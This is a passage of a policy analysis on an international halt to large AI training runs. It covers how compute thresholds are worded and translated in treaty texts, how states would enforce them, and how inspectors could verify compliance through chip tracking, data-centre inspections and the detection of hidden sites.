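The list of traits is the only one of these tests that depends on what a model can do and not at all on its size. It is also the hardest for an honest company to comply with, because a company such as Tarn knows before training how many operations it has planned but can't be sure which traits its model will have.

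Numbers still need careful wording. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers usually count this as two operations, but some count it as one, which would halve the reported size of Tarn's run. The EU act counts "floating point operations", so a company that trained with whole-number arithmetic could argue that its run was exempt. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by counting both kinds of operation.

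A translator of MIRI's draft could also lower the registration limit from sixteen H100 chips to one by confusing two units. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations a second, while a single H100 scores 15,840 on the scale that American export rules use, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Negotiators should write thresholds in figures, because the names of large numbers differ between languages. A *quadrillion* is 10^24 in French but 10^15 in English.

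### Treaties with several official texts

When negotiators produce a treaty in several languages, they decide which versions are authentic, meaning that they carry legal force. Any other translation is only an aid to readers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has five authentic texts, in English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese, and UN treaties now usually add Arabic.

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties, governs conflicts between authentic texts. It works in steps:

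1. All authentic texts have equal force, unless the parties have agreed that one of them prevails.
2. Interpreters presume that a term means the same thing in every text.
3. If the texts seem to differ, interpreters look at the ordinary meaning of the words in context, the purpose of the treaty and, where necessary, the record of the negotiations.
4. If a difference remains, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

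The United States never ratified the convention, and China joined in 1997. The International Court of Justice treats Article 33 as a statement of customary law, so the article matters for both countries.

The court applied the last step in a death penalty case. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The court ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep him alive while the court considered the case, but Arizona executed him the same day. The United States argued that such orders were not binding. The English text of the court's statute lets it indicate measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text says *doivent être prises*, "must be taken".

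In 2001 the court held that its orders are binding, settling a question that had been open since the two wordings were written in 1920. Neither text prevailed over the other, so the judges turned to the statute's purpose, which is to let the court settle disputes. The court cannot do that if one side is free to destroy the thing in dispute.

The same reasoning would favour a strict reading of a halt. The preamble to MIRI's draft says the treaty is meant to prevent a technology that could kill everyone, so a judge choosing between two meanings would probably pick the safer one. But neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Without a special clause in the treaty, a disagreement between them might never reach a judge, leaving diplomats to argue over it, each relying on the text in their own language.

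The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance that one text prevails. China's 2003 investment treaty with Germany has Chinese, German and English versions, and the English one prevails if they differ. That works because English is neither country's language. It wouldn't be neutral in a treaty between China and the United States, so their negotiators would have to pick a third language or, more realistically, rely on definitions that leave little to translate.

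### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists distinguish AI safety (preventing a system from doing harm) from AI security (protecting systems and countries from attackers). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Russian and Spanish, two other UN languages, also normally use a single word for both.

Economic Daily's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI Worldwide", 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, welcomes the dialogue between Washington and Beijing as a way to manage *anquan* risks. It also expresses hope that the two countries will agree on how to keep systems *anquan* and controllable. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an English translator has to choose each time. An American who reads "safety risks" will think of a model that escapes human control, while one who reads "security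 risks" may think of espionage.

In a treaty, the translation of "safety evaluations" could open a gap in the ban. Article IV lets the agency's council permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for such evaluations by a two-thirds vote. The natural Chinese translation, *anquan pinggu*, is already a term in Chinese law. Since 2023, companies have had to carry out an *anquan pinggu* before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and the official standard for generative AI covers politically forbidden content as well as technical faults. A Chinese company could ask for permission by arguing that a large run was part of this legal process, and the Chinese text would support that argument.

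Nuclear negotiators have solved this problem. In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. AI negotiators could borrow this distinction, or they could avoid the word and list the permitted activities, such as tests that do not change a model's parameters.

### "SI" in Washington and "AI" in Beijing

The US and Chinese governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published an English account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Chinese wording comes from *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points of consensus published by the state news agency Xinhua.

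| | White House | Chinese government, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | 中美人工智能对话 (China–US artificial intelligence dialogue) |
| Status | Established | Agreed to establish | 同意建立 (agreed to establish) |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | 今年11月 (November this year) |
| The channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents | 人工智能事件 (artificial intelligence incidents or events) |

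Berkowitz reports another White House statement that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". None of these Chinese texts uses the term. When a journalist asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that all parties could hold further discussions and seek consensus (Zhao, 2026, in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). Since the ministry was still offering to seek consensus, the two sides had probably not agreed on the term.

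The reply then changed in translation. Reuters reported, in a story ChinaTechNews carried as *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026), that Beijing said it "valued" Washington's use of the term. The Chinese verb, *zhongshi*, means to give something weight, and its object was the American position, not the new name. Beijing was politely not agreeing, but the English translation made its reply sound close to praise.

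The difference in names matters very little for a programme of talks, because officials in the two countries are talking about the same technology. Trump's executive order of 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set.

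The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned "Super Intelligence" in English and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the literal translation, in Chinese. Under Trump's definition, the English text would outlaw spam filters. Chinese specialists use *chaoji zhineng* for machines that far exceed human intelligence, so on that reading the Chinese text would outlaw nothing that Tarn or its rival has built so far. A judge applying Article 33 would be unlikely to conclude that the parties had meant to ban spam filters, but until someone ruled on it, each government could accuse the other of a violation and quote an authentic text in support.

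The incident channel has a milder version of the problem, since neither government has defined "incident". An American officer might take "SI incidents" to mean accidents with the most advanced models. The Chinese *shijian* covers any kind of event, so a Chinese official could use the channel to complain about a forged video.

Americans don't agree on the term either. Giella reports that the State Department describes its programme for AI supply chains as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing statutes and contracts unchanged, so the old term keeps its legal force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call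 AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

The United States and China have signed an agreement with mismatched texts before. When they established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English version of their joint communiqué had the United States "acknowledge" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version used *chengren*, which is closer to "recognise". American officials told the Senate that they considered the English text binding. The ambiguity helped both governments sign, and they have argued over it ever since. A first agreement on AI may need some vagueness, but a limit on training runs should be precise, because Tarn's engineers need to know whether they may start a run.

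### From the treaty to Tarn

A signature rarely binds a country by itself. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. President Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A president can also make an agreement without the Senate, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can leave it as easily, as Trump did in 2018. China ratifies important treaties through the Standing Committee of its legislature, which follows the party leadership. China could therefore ratify a halt more easily than the United States, which would have more reason to worry about whether other countries could rely on its promise. The present US administration is far from ratifying a halt. Kratsios said in September that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global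 governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Once a treaty is in force, most countries still need a statute before they can punish anyone. Lawmakers have to create an offence, set a penalty and give a regulator the power to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to make the banned activities a crime at home and to apply that law to its own nationals abroad.

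National courts then interpret the statute in their own way. In 2006 and 2007 Carol Anne Bond put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose definition of a chemical weapon literally covered what she had done. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a weapon. A statute that defines "superintelligence" as any model above 10^24 FLOP runs the same risk, because a judge may feel that the accused built an ordinary chatbot. A law that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP without using the word "superintelligence" would make that defence harder to argue.

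Changing the limit is also harder in criminal law than in a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the international agency could lower the limits immediately for security reasons, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the limit fell tenfold on a Monday, Country A might not be able to prosecute Tarn for a run it started on Tuesday, because many constitutions require a legislature to define crimes and publish them in advance. A country could let its regulator enforce the new limit at once with stop orders, and reserve prison for runs above the limit in the statute.

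Penalties vary widely. Under the EU act, the developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would impose at least $1 million a day, and Sanders and Casar's bill includes prison sentences. If Tarn rented its 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each, it would pay about $430 million. A fine of $1 million a day would add $90 million, which a company might accept as a cost of training. Article IV of MIRI's draft obliges each party to prevent oversized runs but sets no minimum penalty, so a government could pass a law with a trivial fine and claim to have complied.

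### Who the developer is when the work spans three countries

Suppose Tarn's headquarters is in Country A, its rented chips are in Country B, and the engineers who start and monitor the run live in Country C. MIRI's draft forbids each party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct a run above the limits, but that wording doesn't specify who is conducting Tarn's run. Country A could blame the engineers. Country B could reply that its cloud company only rented out machines, and Country C could say its residents were following instructions from headquarters.

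The EU act holds the "provider" responsible, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Tarn would become the provider only when it offered the model in Europe, which is too late to halt its training. The act's idea of counting total computation is more useful. If Tarn split its run evenly among cloud companies in four countries, each would run 7.5 × 10^25 operations, less than the American bill's threshold. The rule therefore has to add up the computation used to train a model across all data centres.

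Three overlapping offences would leave fewer gaps than one definition of a developer. Country A could forbid companies to order or pay for a banned run, Country B could forbid data centres to host one, and Country C could forbid its residents to operate one. Two countries might then prosecute the same run, but that is a much smaller problem than a run that nobody can prosecute. The hosting offence is the hardest to write because cloud companies normally don't look at what their customers compute. Country B would have to make them identify large customers and add up the chip-hours each one uses.

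The thresholds should also match. Most countries extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. If Country A bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and Country C only those above 10^26, an engineer living in Country C who conducted a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Tarn would be safe from extradition to Country A.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had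 proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Much of the delay came from definitions. The Pentagon has long defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition is broad enough to include some missile defences already in service. In a 2018 paper, China proposed a definition that required several features at once, including that humans could not stop the weapon after launch and that it could learn to exceed their expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it while giving up little. Governments could likewise define "superintelligence" so narrowly that a ban would rule out little they want to build.

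The forum is also slow because it decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Campaigners against landmines got around this by leaving the forum. In October 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Campaigners could accept their absence because each country that gives up mines saves lives. A halt meant to prevent loss of control could not work this way, because it would leave out the countries with the largest training runs.

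With a compute threshold, AI negotiators would have less to argue about over definitions, but they would still have to settle whether the rule is binding. Governments have left that question open for thirteen years in their talks on weapons. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 25 times larger by the time the weapons experts finish their draft.

### What people in different countries think of AI

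A halt that takes years to negotiate also has to survive elections, and even governments that don't hold elections pay some attention to public opinion. Surveys that ask the same questions in several countries find much more favorable views of AI in China than in the West. In late 2025 the public-relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries. In China 87% said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. A 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

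Public opinion on regulation looks more favourable to a treaty. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, in late 2024 and early 2025. Some 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international law to play a part. But these surveys measured trust and the desire for rules, and someone who wants AI companies to label fake videos may have no interest in stopping a training run.

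The Chinese figures need some caution. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did when the survey method hid individual answers. AI is a less sensitive subject, so the distortion is probably smaller, and only a huge one would close a gap of more than 40 points.

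The language of a survey also affects how people answer it. Anne-Wil Harzing gave students in 24 countries the same questionnaire, some in English and others in their own language. Answers differed less between countries when the questionnaire was in English.

A question about a halt would be particularly hard to translate. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. In Chinese, "safe" would become *anquan*, and some respondents would think of leaked data or foreign hackers. Survey firms usually check a questionnaire by having a second translator put it back into the original language, but this would not reveal the problem, because the second translator would reasonably write "safe".

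### Campaigning across borders

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is its American counterpart. Volunteers form national groups, such as France's Pause IA, that lobby their own legislators in their own language. The groups all propose the same treaty, which would pause training of the most powerful systems. They also time joint protests around international meetings. In May 2024, days before an AI summit in Seoul, supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries, though only about twenty people turned up in London.

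With crowds that small, the campaigners have achieved more by approaching politicians. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise it made at the Seoul summit. By the end of that year, ControlAI, a separate London group, had won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Britain is home to Google DeepMind but has few of the world's AI chips.

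Several countries whose participation a halt would need give campaigners much less freedom. China requires police permission for demonstrations and puts foreign charities under police supervision. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates effectively prohibit protest, and Singapore restricts it tightly. Public anger can still change Chinese policy, as when the government abandoned its strict Covid rules within weeks of the street protests of November 2022. But those rules had confined millions of people to their homes, whereas training runs inconvenience almost nobody, and most Chinese survey respondents say they like AI.

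When a campaign can put pressure on only the Western side of a rivalry, its opponents can easily accuse it of helping the other side, however sincere its members are. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. That same month a few Muscovites formed an independent peace group, and the Soviet authorities soon put its founder, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. President Reagan suggested that foreign agents were manipulating the American movement. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump has likewise called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage.

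In China, scientists are better placed than protesters to raise the subject. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which publishes joint statements in English and Chinese. Participants have included Andrew Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao also signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and his support probably influences Chinese officials more than any foreign march could.

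## Checking compliance across borders

Even if scientists such as Yao convinced Chinese officials that a halt was in China's interest, those officials would want evidence that American companies had stopped too, and American officials would want the same from China. In the assurance game, Country A loses 5 if it halts while Country B carries on. Without verification, Country A can only guess at *p*, the chance that Country B will keep its word. Good checks raise that estimate before the halt begins. They also limit the damage if the estimate was wrong, because Country A can let Tarn restart within weeks of a violation instead of finding out only when a rival has finished its model.

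Checks can work without catching every violation. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a government that wants to keep its cheating secret will be deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If Country B would gain 30 from being the only one still training and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 30% is enough. If it would lose only 40, the chance has to be above 75%. The loss depends on how the other parties respond to violations. Even a high chance of detection may not deter Country B if its leaders expect the secret run to make them too powerful to punish.

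Three studies cover most of the ways to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI estimates how long each method would take to develop. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the literature and held 18 interviews, mostly to find errors in their own proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals and asked how small a data centre must be for inspectors to miss it.

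### What a foreign inspector lacks

A national regulator who suspects Tarn can get a search warrant, seize computers and question employees under oath. The regulator can also ask Tarn's cloud company and chip supplier for their records, and neither has much reason to lie for Tarn. A foreign inspector has only the access the treaty grants. The host government issues the visa, provides the escort, controls the police, and may have influence over the electricity company and the careers of everyone the inspector interviews.

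If a government is behind a violation, the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be working together against the inspector. Several computer-security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this was unlike the threats they normally plan for, in which at least one of the four is usually honest.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into four questions. Did the declared computing happen as the operator described it? Did it obey the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Are there undeclared data centres? A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so answering three of them very well achieves little if the inspectors can't answer the fourth.

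### Counting chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where companies make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's identity there and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to the data centre that installs it. This needs cameras, paperwork and access but no new technology, and they think governments could set up a registry in less than a year. The registry would reveal few secrets, though companies would have to disclose how many chips they own and where they keep them, which an enemy could use to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

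A factory count detects new chips that go missing. It does not cover chips sold before the count began or chips from factories outside the agreement. Even a small gap in coverage matters. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. A registry that covered 99% of them would leave out 202,000, about twice as many as Tarn needs.

Existing records are much less complete than that. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of these would be traced with more work, leaving roughly a million unexplained.

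A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This reveals the chip's region but not its building, and some governments might prefer that. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against a government, and expect a reliable version of this check to take two to four years.

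### Chips that have left the records

Smuggling shows how hard it is to track chips after a sale. Even the best estimates of how many are smuggled are very uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for China by the end of 2025 differ by enough chips for thirteen runs like Tarn's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

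In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. Senators from both parties questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

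Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, his defence is that the company did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told it. Whoever is right, the affair counts against any system based on sales records. Nvidia is an American company that has to obey American law, and Congress can summon its chief executive, yet the US government still lost track of hundreds of thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to follow each chip until someone installed it, and check later that it was still there.

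Smuggled chips would also complicate China's entry into an agreement. Declaring them would expose the companies that bought them and the middlemen who supplied them, but leaving them out would put Beijing in violation from the first day. An amnesty for every chip a country declares on joining would be unpopular in Washington but probably worth it, since the alternative is to leave enough hardware for several training runs uncounted.

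### Declaring and inspecting data centres

Most chips already in use would come under supervision through declarations. Each government would list its AI data centres and the number and type of chips in each, and inspectors would visit to check. They would not have to look at every chip. Suppose Country B declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check 300 of the declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

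1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If only 100 chips were missing, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same confidence.

Between visits, cameras and guarded exits can show whether anyone has removed or added chips. Arms control offers a precedent. For thirteen years from 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart estimate that physical inspections of data centres could begin in under a year, and joint monitoring of this kind in under two. Concentrating chips in fewer, larger buildings would make the checks cheaper, and companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

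Inspectors inevitably learn something about a building's layout, suppliers and security. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips away from military bases and from computers that do other work, so that a government has fewer legitimate reasons to refuse entry. Inspections miss sites that nobody declared. They also don't show what the chips are computing, which matters because the same chips can usually do both training and inference.

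### Telling training from inference

Switching chips off is the simplest way to be sure they are not training a model, but a halt on training is meant to leave inference running. Inspectors could also read the code, which would work today but would expose some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. The other methods are meant to reveal less, and most need development. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each would take.

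| Method | What inspectors see | Main weakness | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the connections between groups of chips | Network equipment | Also restricts some permitted work | Under 1 year |
| Compare power use and network traffic with an approved baseline | The code once, then sensor readings | Needs a new baseline after major software changes | Under 2 years |
| Repeat parts of the declared work | A pass or fail, if the test computers are secure | Needs computers that both sides trust | 1–5 years |
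| Put a secure monitoring device beside each chip | Whatever the parties agree | Needs mass production of new hardware | 2–5 years |

Slowing the connections works because a large training run needs very fast links across the whole data centre. A small group of chips can answer a user's question over a slow link, since it only has to receive the question and send back text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They would check the cables and switches without seeing the code or the model. The limit might be too tight for services that generate video, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Slowing the connections still looks like the best option for a halt that has to start soon.

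Measuring only a chip's power use is less reliable. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as inference if it accepted an efficiency loss of perhaps 20%, which is a small loss for a state. Chips that can only do inference would avoid this problem. Some companies already sell chips designed for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train on them. Chips that make training impractical would take years to design and produce in large numbers.

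Repeating declared work is the most informative method. Suppose Country A permits Tarn to train a small model. During training, Tarn regularly saves copies of the model and records the data and settings it used. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the training at random, repeat them on a separate cluster and check that the results match Tarn's records. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply the cluster's computers while Tarn's side controls what information leaves the room. Inspectors then add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the data centre could have done in that time. If the remaining capacity is too small for a banned run, the site passes.

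The remainder is hard to measure because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run with a declared size of 10^25 FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10^25, and an operator could use that uncertainty to hide other work. Suppose inspectors can account for all but 5% of a year's computation at a site with 100,000 H100s. At Tarn's efficiency, the missing 5% amounts to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth of Tarn's planned run but more than 60 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a method precise enough to enforce a high threshold may be too imprecise to enforce a low one.

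Other researchers want to record what goes in and out of a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable between the chips and the outside world. Each device computes a short fingerprint of the data that passes, without keeping the data itself. An auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint, so the operator cannot substitute different data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also sketches a complete system that could be added to existing data centres. He calls it a working draft and asks engineers and diplomats to point out mistakes.

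Monitoring features inside AI chips could in principle show exactly what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues consider these features the hardest to trust, because chip designers put speed before security and often cannot fix a flaw after manufacture. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices beside the chips can be simpler, and both sides can inspect their design.

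Very little money has gone into building any of this. According to Baker and colleagues, one leading design for secure monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about a thousandth of what Tarn would pay for its chips. Scher and Thiergart think a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions of many methods within months and robust ones within a few years.

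### Searching for sites nobody declared

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because its chips produce so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. The smaller the site, the more it looks like other buildings. The table shows how well Koopmanschap and Barten expect three methods to work if nobody is trying to hide the site.

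| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Work | Work | Work partly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Fail | Fail | Fail |

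If the operator tries to hide the site, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 chips and fail at the smaller sizes. Satellites require no permission from the host and reveal little that governments cannot already see. Aircraft need access to the host's airspace. Electricity records require the cooperation of the host's power companies, expose the habits of unrelated businesses, and miss any site that generates its own power. A site of 10,000 chips is also hard to distinguish by its power use, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and Bitcoin mines use similar amounts of electricity around the clock.

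None of these methods shows what the computers inside a building are doing. For that, governments have spies, intercepted communications and people who talk. Baker and colleagues rely on people for three of their six layers of verification, each of which is meant to provide a separate check on all four questions:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
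- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence agencies

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and could start almost at once. Employees would see part of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and have a way to report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Scher and Thiergart would add a guarantee of asylum. Inspectors would agree in advance on a narrow list of questions, so that employees would not reveal unrelated secrets.

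Relying on insiders to report violations is appealing because training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, and a government would choose the most loyal people and watch them. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. If Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, a secret project in a few years might need very few programmers, though it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

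Secret research is harder to find than secret training because it can need far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including several for finding covert projects.

### The enforcement breaking point

Some measures stop working once training runs become small enough. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. To find where enforcement fails first, they divide it into three tasks: preventing the use of supervised chips to break the rules, bringing all new chips under supervision, and finding existing unsupervised chips.

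They believe governments could manage supervised chips and new chips today, if necessary by cutting the power to a data centre or stopping production at the factory. Neither measure depends much on the size of the training run, but finding hidden chips does, so enforcement as a whole fails when a run is small enough that its hidden chips can't be found. They estimate that, without deliberate hiding, this happens at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of the work, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than that.

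That conclusion is more hopeful than the evidence justifies. The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limitation and say that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also accept that a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. A government that broke a halt would try to hide it, so the estimate that assumes no concealment mostly describes violations by careless companies.

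A breaking point in chips also has to be compared with a ban in FLOP. Four of the eight proposals they reviewed set a number. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, share the highest. At Tarn's efficiency of 40%, a site with 10,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, which gives these times:

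| Proposal | Largest permitted run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |

A hidden site just small enough to escape satellites could therefore exceed MIRI's limit in three or four days, but would need nearly two and a half years for a run like Tarn's. Satellites can help a lot with enforcing a high limit, while enforcing a low one depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are. Hidden sites also become more of a problem over time, as developers learn to train the same model on fewer chips.

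The eight proposals cover hidden sites least. Of the 34 kinds of measure in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, 15 concern chips already under supervision, 11 new chips and eight hidden ones. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden sites. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors.

### Where the three studies disagree

The studies differ most on how much to rely on searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellites as a useful first filter. Baker and colleagues class them as only a supplement, because a state could get around them even if they worked as intended. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and that twenty such clusters in different places might together carry out a training run that needs 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive,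 a state could afford it. They would focus mostly on tracking chips from the factory, and expect searches for buildings to be effective only if the sites that matter have more than about 50,000 chips.

On this point the case for tracking chips seems stronger, because every chip has to come from one of a few factories, wherever it ends up. But tracking cannot find chips that went missing before it began. To find those, governments need satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Otherwise they have to wait for the chips to wear out.

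They also disagree about how hard it is to check the chips inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem solvable now, while Scher and Thiergart call it difficult, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent most technical checks until more research is done. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of success. An inspector who can switch off a data centre can prevent it from training a model. It is much harder to prevent training while millions of people keep using the same chips for inference, but a halt that shut down everyone's AI services would have few supporters.

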